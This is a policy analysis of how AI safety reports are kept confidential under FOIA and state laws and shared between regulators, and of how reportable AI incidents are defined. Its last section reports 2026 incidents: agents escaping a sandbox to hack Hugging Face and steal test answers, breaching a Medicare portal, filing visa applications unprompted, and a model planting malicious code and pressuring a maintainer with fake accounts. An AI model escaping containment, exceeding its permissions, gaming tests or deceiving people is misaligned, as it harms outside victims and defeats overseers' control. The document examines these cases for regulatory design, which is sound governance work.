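In *Seife v. FDA*, the journalist Charles Seife sought documents that the drug company Sarepta had submitted to get a drug approved. The FDA released more than 45,000 pages but blacked out parts of some. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, let the redactions stand but rejected the government's argument that losing confidentiality is a harm in itself. The court held that an agency must show that release would foreseeably harm the company's commercial or financial interests, although the harm need not be substantial (Crowell & Moring, *Second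 Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*). A federal judge in California had accepted the government's argument in 2019, and the Ninth Circuit did not need to choose between the two views in the workforce case.

The Second Circuit's approach creates a problem for AI safety reports, because publishing one may mainly endanger people other than the developer. Suppose a developer reports a simple trick that makes its model help with a cyberattack. Attackers could use a published report, but Exemption 4 protects the developer's business interests rather than the attackers' victims. The agency would have to argue that publication would also drive away the developer's customers, or find another exemption. It could try to classify the report, but that would limit which officials and company staff could read it.

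### When information is commercial

Lawyers used to argue mostly about the word "confidential". Since 2019 they have paid more attention to "commercial", because Exemption 4 can protect only trade secrets and commercial or financial information, however carefully a company guards anything else.

The D.C. Circuit (2023) considered the meaning of "commercial" in a case about companies that supplied a drug for federal executions. The government wanted to withhold their names because publicity could hurt their business. The court said the information itself must have a commercial function or nature, and that commercial consequences from its release are not enough.

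The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to the workforce reports. It held that information is commercial if a company made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. One of the contractors, Allied Universal, sells its security guards' time, and argued that its number of guards revealed how much it could sell. The court thought the connection too indirect, because sales also depended on things the reports left out, such as the guards' schedules and wages.

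This reasoning could apply to several proposed measures of research automation. The number of research staff a developer still employs is workforce data. The share of AI-written code that people review describes how the developer works, not what it sells or earns. A developer could argue that both figures reveal how fast its next product will improve, but the court rejected an argument from Allied Universal that was at least as direct. People can bring FOIA lawsuits where they live, so a journalist in California could rely on the ruling.

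The claim that incident reports are commercial has a similar weakness. The Department of Justice cites a 1998 decision that records of medical emergencies on flights were not commercial, because the emergencies were chance events that happened to occur on aeroplanes. A model's attempt to disable its monitoring is more closely connected to the developer's business than a passenger's heart attack is to an airline's, so a court might treat a report of it as commercial. Judges have disagreed about compliance programmes. In 2021 one refused to treat information about Volkswagen's programme as commercial, while another accepted that a report on a bank's programme was commercial.

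Exemption 4 also covers only information that came from outside the government. In 1969 a judge ruled that the government's own tests of hearing aids did not qualify, because only the hearing aids had come from the manufacturers. If federal testers measured an AI model's hacking skills themselves, a court could treat their results the same way. In a later case, however, the exemption covered inspectors' observations of the raisins they graded at a company's plants.

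Applied to a developer's filing, these rulings suggest roughly the following:

| Part of the filing | Would Exemption 4 cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new training method | Very probably | It is a secret process for making a valuable product |
| Safety tests of a model on sale | Probably | Courts have treated companies' records of their products' safety as commercial |
| Safety tests of a model used only internally | Less clear | The developer does not sell the model |
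| Computing power used for each kind of research | Less clear | It reveals strategy, but only indirectly describes sales |
| Share of AI-written code that people review | Doubtful | It resembles the workforce data |
| Account of a model evading its monitors | Doubtful | An incident is not necessarily commercial information |
| The regulator's own test results | Doubtful, except for parts that reveal company secrets | The information did not come from the developer |

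ARI's blueprint would exempt "trade secrets" in developers' filings from FOIA. If courts gave the term its usual FOIA meaning, the provision would add little to Exemption 4. The D.C. Circuit limits trade secrets to things directly related to production, such as formulas and manufacturing processes. In 2001 it decided that the features and performance of airbags were not trade secrets because they concerned the finished product. By the same logic, trade secrets could include how a developer trained its model, but probably not what the model did on a particular occasion.

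### Laws that forbid release

Banks have a broader exemption. Exemption 8 covers material contained in or related to examination, operating or condition reports for agencies that regulate financial institutions. Nobody has to show that the material is commercial or that the bank kept it private. But the agency must still foresee harm from release, according to the training presentation *Foreseeable Harm* (Pollack and Singh, 2023). AI developers are not financial institutions, so Exemption 8 would not cover their filings even if Congress copied the rest of bank supervision.

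Exemption 3 would be more useful for AI. It lets an agency withhold whatever another federal statute protects, and Pollack and Singh note that the agency does not have to show foreseeable harm. The other statute must either leave the agency no discretion to release the information or specify clearly what to withhold. If Congress passed the statute after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3. A new bill that called AI reports "confidential" without citing the exemption could therefore fail to protect them.

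In 2022, Congress passed a law that exempts cyberattack reports by critical infrastructure companies from FOIA and state public-records laws. Companies also keep their legal privileges when they report. An AI law with the same exemption would protect incident reports without requiring a judge to decide whether information about a model's misbehavior is "commercial".

A statute that specifically bars disclosure may also help an agency recover records it released by mistake. In July 2025 a judge let the federal firearms agency take back records that it had wrongly released to a gun owners' group. The American Society of Access Professionals' *FOIA Court Case Presentation Materials* (2026) explains that the judge relied partly on Exemption 3, because a separate law prohibited the release of most of the information. An appeal was still pending in January 2026. Even if an agency can take records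 back, a competitor that has already read about a training method will still know it.

The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or certain financial details without legal authority. A convicted employee must lose their job and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit treated the Act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4, so officials could not choose to release exempt information unless another law allowed it. The Supreme Court has since widened Exemption 4, and the Department of Justice acknowledges that the Act may no longer cover everything the exemption does.

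However, the Act would not protect information that falls outside Exemption 4, because FOIA itself authorises its release and an official who releases it commits no crime. An AI developer could be confident that an official would not casually give its algorithms to a rival, but the Act would not stop a judge from ordering the release of an incident report.

### The exemptions in California and New York

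FOIA does not apply to state agencies, which have their own public-records laws. California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from employees who raise concerns. The Office of Emergency Services receives the internal-use assessments and must limit access to staff who need to know their contents. New York's RAISE Act has a similar exemption for developers' reports. Neither state's exemption depends on whether a safety incident counts as commercial information.

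California's legislature exempted internal-use assessments from public disclosure, although they are the filings most likely to describe research automation. SB 53 does require an anonymised annual summary of critical safety incidents, starting in 2027. That summary could show that incidents had increased, but not how much research a particular company had handed over to AI.

California may pass some of the reports to the federal government, and FOIA, rather than the state exemptions, would then apply to the federal copy. Exemption 3 covers only information protected by federal statutes, so the federal agency could not rely on SB 53. It would probably use Exemption 4, which can cover information from a state government, and would face the same arguments about what is commercial.

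### The breach at the bank regulator

Despite strict secrecy laws, an intruder read the email of the OCC, which supervises national banks. The intruder used a service account, a type meant for software, that had administrator privileges over the agency's mailboxes. Microsoft noticed the unusual activity and warned the agency on February 11, 2025, according to a letter from the OCC (2025) to bank chief executives. The agency confirmed the intrusion the next day and disabled the account.

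By then the intruder had probably had access for about 20 months. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reports that the breach is thought to have begun in June 2023 and exposed more than 150,000 emails from over 100 officials and staff. The OCC announced the breach on February 26 but did not establish how serious it was and tell Congress until April (Sagalow, 2025).

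The emails included information that banks had provided for supervision, including highly sensitive details about their finances. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*, they may also have included assessments of weaknesses in the banks' computer security and the contents of secret government demands for information in terrorism and espionage cases. A thief could use the security assessments to plan further attacks on the banks.

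After the breach, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Bank of America looked for more secure channels, according to Bursztynsky in *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau*. All three were legally required to cooperate with the OCC, but the breach still reduced what they were willing to send. The OCC hired two security companies to investigate the breach and check the separate systems banks use to send large files. One company found no sign that the intruder had compromised other accounts.

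An AI regulator would be at least as attractive a target, especially if it held the annexes on insider threats that the IAPS guide proposes. The regulator could avoid holding such documents by reading them at the company, as bank examiners increasingly do. FOIA also usually wouldn't cover documents read this way, because it applies only to records that an agency has created or obtained.

But if the regulator kept no copy, investigators might later be unable to establish what its officials had read, and the company could change the document without anyone noticing. The regulator could keep a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered even one word. The company would have to preserve the original, and the inspector would write a dated note of what it contained. The note would still need protection, but a stolen note would do much less damage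 than a stolen security plan.

### Secrets that protect the regulator

Secrecy can also hide failures by companies and by the officials who oversee them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aeroplanes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that it had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about flight-control software that contributed to the crashes. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed the software and proposed new pilot training. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, wanted the documents behind this decision, so that the public would not have to rely on the judgement of an agency that Boeing had misled.

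The FAA found more than 100 documents and withheld or redacted most of them. The D.C. Circuit upheld this in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023). The head of the FAA had promised transparency, and Boeing's chief executive had promised the "most open book the world has ever seen", but the court found these promises too general to require the documents' release. It also let the FAA withhold some of its own comments because they would have revealed Boeing's technical data and its methods of showing that the aircraft met safety rules. Fierce Sensors' *How Boeing secrets in two deadly 737 MAX crashes are shielding FAA* covers critics' complaint that this secrecy protected the agency from scrutiny of its own incompetence.

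In *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, Varadarajan (2024) argues that the Supreme Court's 2019 decision made it easier for companies to hide health risks, environmental damage and failures of oversight. Justice Stephen Breyer expressed a similar worry in a separate opinion in that case, writing that FOIA "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". A developer and its regulator could both want to hide a report showing that the developer had lost control of a model and that the regulator had ignored an earlier warning.

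Keeping documents secret did not prevent all scrutiny of the 737 MAX. A congressional committee published a long investigation, and the FAA published a summary of its own review. The FAA also checked Boeing's objections itself and released material when it disagreed with them. This is good evidence against a complete cover-up. But the outside experts who supported Flyers Rights could not use a summary to check the engineering, where the next mistake might be.

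The nuclear industry combines compulsory public event reports with private criticism from INPO. An AI statute could strike a similar compromise by forbidding the release of training methods, security details and staff interviews, but requiring the regulator to publish the basic facts of each serious incident once the company has fixed the weakness. The regulator should also publish its own conclusions, as the FDA has begun to do with its rejection letters, because officials who can keep their reasoning secret face few consequences if it is wrong.

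## Can regulators share confidential reports across borders?

The secrecy rules that protect a report at home can also stop a regulator from sending it to a foreign regulator who needs it. An AI developer might have its head office in California, a research team in London and a data centre in Sweden. If one of its internal models misbehaved, officials in each country might know only part of what had happened. They could rely on the developer to inform them all, but the Japanese bank that the PRA fined in 2017 had withheld information from it and blamed New York's secrecy rules. Regulators can avoid this problem by sharing information directly, if the law allows it.

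### Legal permission to share

A firm gives a regulator confidential information under a law that limits who may read it and for what purpose. An official who sends it abroad without authority may break that law, and the foreign regulator might have to publish the information under its own country's law.

Since 1991, Congress has allowed American bank regulators to share what they learn from supervision with foreign bank regulators. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with foreign supervisors*, the Federal Reserve, the OCC or the FDIC must first decide that sharing is appropriate and "will not prejudice the interests of the United States". Where necessary, the agency must also get the foreign regulator to agree to keep the information confidential as far as its own law allows.

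Since 2006 the statute has also protected information that foreign regulators share with American ones. An American bank agency generally cannot be forced to release this information if the foreign regulator has stated in writing that publication would break its own law, and if the information arrived under a memorandum of understanding or the agency's established procedures. The provision counts as an Exemption 3 law, so the agency does not have to argue that the information is "commercial". Congressional committees can still demand the information, and the agency can still obey a court order in a case that the government brought.

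The European Union sets stricter conditions. *Cooperation agreements*, an article of its main banking directive, allows information-sharing agreements with non-EU regulators only if those regulators guarantee secrecy at least as strict as the EU's own. The regulators may use the information only for supervision. If it came from another EU country, that country must expressly agree before anyone passes it on.

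The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's national bank supervisors, assesses whether foreign regulators' secrecy rules are equivalent to the EU's. In December 2025 the EBA (2025) listed the rules of China's National Financial Regulatory Administration and the two British financial regulators as equivalent. Political rivalry therefore does not rule out sharing between bank regulators. But the list covers only secrecy, not whether European supervisors need an agreement with their Chinese counterparts or should invite them to meetings.

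The banking statute names only the bank agencies, so Congress would have to give an American AI regulator similar permission to share reports abroad. The national-interest test would also be harder to pass. An official can usually tell a foreign colleague about a bank's bad loans without helping a foreign rival, but might think that almost any detail of how a leading AI developer automates its research would help one.

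### Who belongs to a supervisory college

A supervisory college is a standing group of regulators from different countries who oversee the same international firm. Bank regulators cooperated more loosely for decades before they set up formal colleges, mostly in the years just before the 2008 crisis and after it. The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from many countries, set out the international guidance in *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014). These principles are not law, but the EU has a binding version.

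Suppose a Swedish bank owns smaller banks in Poland and Brazil. The Swedish regulator is the home supervisor, responsible for the whole group, and the Polish and Brazilian regulators are host supervisors, responsible for the local banks. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), the home supervisor sets up the college of supervisors, chairs it and decides who attends each meeting.

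Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025), the Swedish regulator must invite the Polish one as a full member. It must invite the Brazilian one as an observer if Brazil's secrecy rules are equivalent and the Brazilian bank holds more than 1% of the group's assets, including off-balance-sheet items. The Swedish regulator can restrict observers to the parts of a meeting that concern their work.

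Supervisors tend to share less as more of them join a college. The Basel Committee therefore describes a two-level arrangement. A "core" college of a few supervisors, sometimes only two, discusses the details, while a "universal" college gives a wider group more general information. A host can be left out because its local bank is a tiny part of an international group, even if that bank holds much of a small country's savings. The committee encourages home supervisors to take this into account and to explain, if asked, why they left a host out.

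### What members share and decide

Core colleges of the largest banks should meet in person at least once a year. Between meetings, members use calls and secure websites, and at least one home supervisor has sent hosts a quarterly newsletter. The EU rules require different information as a situation gets worse:

| Situation | What supervisors share |
|---|---|
| Routine | Agreed indicators of capital, liquidity, funding and the quality of loans; results of reviews and inspections; penalties |
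| An event that could seriously harm the group | Its nature and severity, its effect on capital and liquidity, and the danger of it spreading to other countries |
| Emergency | The cause and expected impact, what the bank and its supervisors have done or plan to do, and the latest capital and liquidity figures |

College members agree in writing, in advance, what kind of event would seriously harm the banking group they supervise. When one occurs, the home supervisor must tell the supervisors of every part of the group it is likely to affect. In an emergency, the members also coordinate their public statements.

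For the most important banks, separate crisis management groups plan for a possible failure. The Basel Committee acknowledges that it is not always clear when responsibility should pass from the supervisory college to the crisis group. It also says the law may restrict what home supervisors can share in a crisis, when host supervisors most need the information.

Most colleges cannot give orders, and each supervisor keeps its own powers and duties. EU colleges are an exception. The home and host supervisors have four months to agree on how much capital the group and each of its banks must hold. If they fail, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host for its local bank. Any of them can refer the dispute to the EBA before the four months are up, and must then follow its decision.

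### The clauses of a memorandum of understanding

A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement under which regulators agree to share information and protect it. It is usually what the Basel Committee calls a "promise of intent", and it cannot override national law. Before signing one, the committee suggests, a regulator should check whether there is enough cross-border business to justify it, whether the other side's secrecy rules are equivalent, and whether the other side can be trusted in practice. A foreign regulator might reasonably hesitate to trust the OCC after the long breach of its email.

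The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, signed a *Statement of Cooperation* (2020) with the three American bank agencies. The ECB's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) with New York's Department of Financial Services is of particular interest for AI, because the New York department is also the regulator with which large AI developers must register under the RAISE Act. The memorandum covers only banking supervision, but its clauses would be a reasonable starting point for AI:

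- **Permitted use.** Each side may use the other's confidential information only for lawful supervisory purposes.
- **Onward disclosure.** Neither may give it to anyone else without the other's written consent. The main exception lets each side pass it to a list of fellow bank supervisors, who must promise not to spread it further. The other side then gets a monthly notice of what has gone to whom.
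- **Equivalent secrecy.** Everyone who handles the information, including contractors, must be under a legal duty of secrecy.
- **Compelled disclosure.** If the law requires one side to release the information, it must tell the other as far as it legally can. If the other objects, it must take reasonable steps to resist, which can include going to court.

The last clause does not guarantee secrecy, since a regulator that resists a court or legislature may lose. Under the memorandum, each side can also refuse a request for reasons including the public interest, a continuing investigation and a shortage of staff.

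Some of the smaller provisions would suit AI well. A regulator can make an urgent request by telephone if it confirms the request in writing within five working days. The two sides may also share what whistleblowers tell them, where the law permits. This could help if an engineer in London reported a problem with a model that the company kept in California.

An AI memorandum would need to define permitted use more narrowly than "supervisory purposes". It should expressly forbid the receiving side from using a developer's report to guide its own AI purchases or to help its own industry.

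### Iceland, Lehman and later reviews

The 2008 crisis showed how weak a host country's position could be. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, had collected savings over the internet in Britain and the Netherlands under the name Icesave. Because it operated there through branches, European rules made Iceland's small regulator mainly responsible for the bank's soundness. When Landsbanki failed that October, the British and Dutch governments compensated savers and then spent years trying to recover the money. Franker reports from Iceland might have warned British and Dutch regulators sooner, but they also had limited power to act on a warning.

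British officials supervised Lehman's main London company, which had carried out the Repo 105 deals. But the company relied on New York for its cash, so its survival depended on decisions made there. When the parent company went bankrupt, the London company could not meet its payments and entered administration the same day.

Recent reviews of European colleges are more encouraging about information sharing than about joint action. For the EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026), staff followed six colleges closely during 2025 and attended nine of their meetings. They judged cooperation good overall, but the home supervisor sometimes drove most of the exchange, and some documents arrived only shortly before meetings. Members also tended to discuss a bank one subsidiary at a time, which left less room to consider risks to the whole group. In some colleges, members settled parts of the decisions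 on capital and liquidity mainly in writing, with little discussion of the proposed numbers.

The EU has separate colleges for preventing money laundering. The EBA (2025) found that these had made supervision more effective by helping members exchange information, but had not yet achieved one key aim, dealing jointly with problems that affect several parts of a group. The EBA is not a neutral judge, because it is a member of the banking colleges, and a fairly calm year cannot show how the colleges would perform in a crisis. But its criticisms are specific, and they suggest that regulators find it easier to exchange documents than to agree on how to respond.

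### Drug and nuclear regulators

The FDA relies on commitments from individual foreign agencies. Its regulations let it share a company's confidential commercial information with a foreign drug regulator if that regulator has shown in writing that it can protect the information. The foreign regulator must also promise not to release it unless the company agrees or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential. The FDA faces stricter rules for sharing trade secrets, but since 2017 it has been able to send the EU complete inspection reports that contain them. This is a useful precedent for sharing AI inspectors' findings without setting up a supervisory college.

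The NRC has bilateral arrangements with dozens of foreign nuclear regulators, mostly to exchange technical information and experience. Sharing reports is easier for the NRC than for the FDA because the NRC already publishes most event reports. Nuclear regulators also contribute to a non-public international database of lessons from plant events.

### What AI institutes can pass on

The agreements among national AI institutes began as partnerships for testing and research. In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed that their institutes would develop tests together and share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the developers' cooperation. An international network of institutes, launched that November, has focused on common testing methods.

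These agreements do not by themselves let one government give another a developer's confidential report. Like the bank regulators' memoranda, they cannot override the law or the contract under which an institute received the information. If a developer showed a model's test results to the American institute in confidence, the institute would need the developer's consent or some other legal authority to share them with the British one. A developer can avoid the problem by giving both institutes access, as in the joint tests, but the developer then decides what each one sees.

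The US government also has little to share about research automation yet, because it has no standing reporting rule. New York's memorandum with the ECB is evidence that a US state agency can make its own arrangements with a foreign regulator, but California would need to make sure that its secrecy rules allowed it to share the internal-use assessments it receives.

### Rivalry, classification and leverage

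Most leading developers are in the United States and China, and each government would fear that the other might use a confidential report to catch up. A worldwide college of regulators, modelled on those in banking, would therefore either exclude one of the two most important home regulators or receive very cautious reports from both.

Classification could limit sharing even between allies. If the United States classified a report on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, British AI officials without the right clearance could not read it. Intelligence agencies could pass on a warning, but the officials who received it might be unable to discuss it with the company. A regulator could reduce this problem by putting the most dangerous details in a separate annex, as the IAPS guide proposes for insider threats, and writing the rest of the report so that allies could read it.

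The third obstacle is that host countries have little leverage. A foreign bank usually needs a local licence to take deposits, whereas a developer can sell access to a model over the internet with few local staff. A host could threaten to restrict sales, but this would hurt its own businesses and would not affect a model the developer used only internally. Hosts may also hear of problems late. Australia's government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

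### The case for a small college

A college of perhaps four or five allied regulators could avoid the worst of these problems. Five regulators would need ten separate memoranda to cover every pair, so a single agreement would be simpler. The American regulator would be the home supervisor for American developers. The core of the college would include only countries where a developer did important research or kept large numbers of chips. Britain would have a strong claim to join for Google, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

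Countries that host research sites or data centres would have something to offer in return for information. Suppose a developer tells the American regulator that it used 100,000 chips for internal research last month. Records from a British data centre show that it used 70,000 chips there, and Swedish records show another 60,000. Neither country would find its own figure suspicious, but together they would show that the developer had left out at least 30,000 chips. British officials could also interview staff in London, which an American inspector might have no right to do.

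The home regulator could make it harder for developers to escape oversight by moving abroad. The Basel Committee thinks a bank should not operate in a country that seriously obstructs the flow of information to the bank's head office. Similarly, an AI law could bar a developer from running its most capable internal models in countries that refuse to cooperate with inspections.

Members of the college could exchange figures on human review, safety test results and accounts of serious incidents, while the home regulator kept details of training methods to itself. They could also copy the EU's practice of agreeing in advance which events each must report to the others. A clear example would be an AI agent breaking into a computer system in a member country.

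Given the European experience, the college should not depend on joint decisions. Each regulator could keep its own powers, but the home regulator could promise to answer a host regulator's serious concern in writing within a fixed time. The United States could still withhold a report whenever it thought its national interest required this, which would remain the main weakness. It would have some reason not to do so often, because its allies could withhold their own records in response.

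Sharing reports with China would probably require a separate and much narrower agreement. In 1986, after the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl disaster, governments on both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a country to warn others of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders, but not to hand over its reactor designs. A similar agreement for AI could require a government to warn others if a model escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers abroad. The warning would need to describe the attack and how to stop it, but not how the developer trained the model.

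## Can a reportable AI incident be defined? The first cases

A regulator can protect or share only the reports it receives. Until 2026, nobody had tested the AI reporting laws on a serious incident. That year, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several organisations. Three American states had passed reporting laws, but only California's was in force, and officials there said it did not cover the best-known break-in.

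### What developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". The three laws define this term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

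1. Somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

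A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Law firms disagree about New York's casualty threshold, though none of the incidents of 2026 came near either figure they give. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives it as 50 people, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives it as 100.

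Developers can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code sets a separate reporting deadline for each type of harm, including serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
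| New York (from January 1, 2027) | The same four | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois (from January 1, 2027) | The same four | 72 hours, as in New York | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the developer's model | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

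In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in California, the first of the four categories would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Yet SB 53's whistleblower section defines the same term to include a theft that causes only financial loss. An earlier draft of the bill was broader, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

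The reports can be very short. California asks for the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, whether it involved internal use, and the reasons the incident qualifies. A developer therefore has to argue that the incident qualifies before officials have seen any evidence. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is backwards, because officials often need the report to work out whether a model deceived anyone or whether the public is in more danger.

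### Quarterly summaries of internal use

SB 53 also requires some reports whether or not an incident has occurred. Every three months, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to a secure portal for submitting these summaries and incident reports. Both are exempt from the state's public-records law.

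A developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the office in writing, but New York's office will have to agree to any other schedule, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Illinois will also require its agency's agreement, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that assessed little would have little to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments can encourage companies to skip them or do them badly unless the law sets a minimum standard. SB 53 partly guards against this. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. They can be fined for not following the framework, but they write it themselves.

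These summaries are the only part of the state laws likely to reveal gradual research automation, since a slow decline in human review is not a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, however, the summaries might not reach other parts of government. The law expressly lets officials forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but does not mention the summaries in that provision. New York's law lets officials forward both summaries and incident reports to other government bodies.

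### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to.

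The public therefore heard about the break-in first from the victim and then from the developer. OpenAI staff disclosed more in August, telling a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as reported by Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. It is easy to see how they could reach this view. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three categories. Arnold and Llerena tested the incident against each part of the fourth:

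- **Deception of the developer.** The agents broke OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and the public does not know whether they tried to hide it.
- **Not a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment, and had not planned for an attack on a real company. This part is arguably met.
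- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with little financial damage is a long way from mass injury.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. But the third part could be read differently. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models evading their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both on a small scale. An official therefore had a reasonable argument for demanding a report.

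OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The EU code's wording probably explains the difference, because it makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if nobody is hurt and no model has deceived its developer. But GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation afterwards or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

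California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the break-in (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain far more information than the short statement that SB 53 requires. But Bonta knew what to investigate only because Hugging Face had noticed the intruder and publicly disclosed the break-in.

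### Four more incidents

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and Australia's government did not learn of it until September. None of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to tell the Australians. They require developers to inform state officials, but not the organisation a model has attacked. Data breach laws don't fill this gap, because they generally require the breached organisation to notify people, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the breach.

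The US government was also slow to hear about an incident on one of its own websites. An Anthropic model under test submitted one visa application through a public State Department form in May and another 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on October 8, about five months after the first application (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relaying a report by Axios). The department had processed none of the applications, and an official said the model had not compromised any department systems. On October 9, Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents but did not name the affected systems.

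No state law required Anthropic to report the applications, since they injured nobody and were not aimed at deceiving Anthropic. The EU code probably did not require it either, because filling in a public form is not a break-in. But most officials would want to know that a model had started filing government applications on its own.

Some versions of Anthropic's Claude also broke into three companies' computers during security tests, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Again, the public learned of this because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

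In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was evaluating Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said that no harm resulted. The model's deception was much clearer than in the Hugging Face case, but it was aimed at a stranger. SB 53's fourth category applies only when a model deceives its own developer, so a model could lie to anyone else without triggering a report under that category.

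### The federal demand and the federal definition

Merken and Scarcella explain that no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but a break-in at another company may not be material.

On October 9, the day after Anthropic contacted the State Department, Axios reported that the White House's AI task force would require companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Aydogan reports that its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. A company that stayed silent would risk angering the administration, which might matter a great deal to a government contractor, but it is unclear what law the company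 would have broken.

The same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator has set. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

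This definition avoids most of the problems in the state laws. It depends on whether the agent did something its operator had not allowed, which a company can usually establish from its own records. It does not require injury, deception or any judgement about catastrophe. The guidance gives unauthorised contact with outsiders as an example, which would cover the visa applications.

| Incident | State definition | EU code | Federal "control incident" |
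|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to California officials | Probably | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Probably not, unless somebody was hurt | Possibly, although the victim was outside Europe | Yes, if nobody told the agent to do it |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Yes, if the actions were "significant" |
| Three companies hacked in tests | Probably not | Probably, if the breaches were serious | Depends on what the testers had told the models to do |
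| Malicious code in a software project | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |

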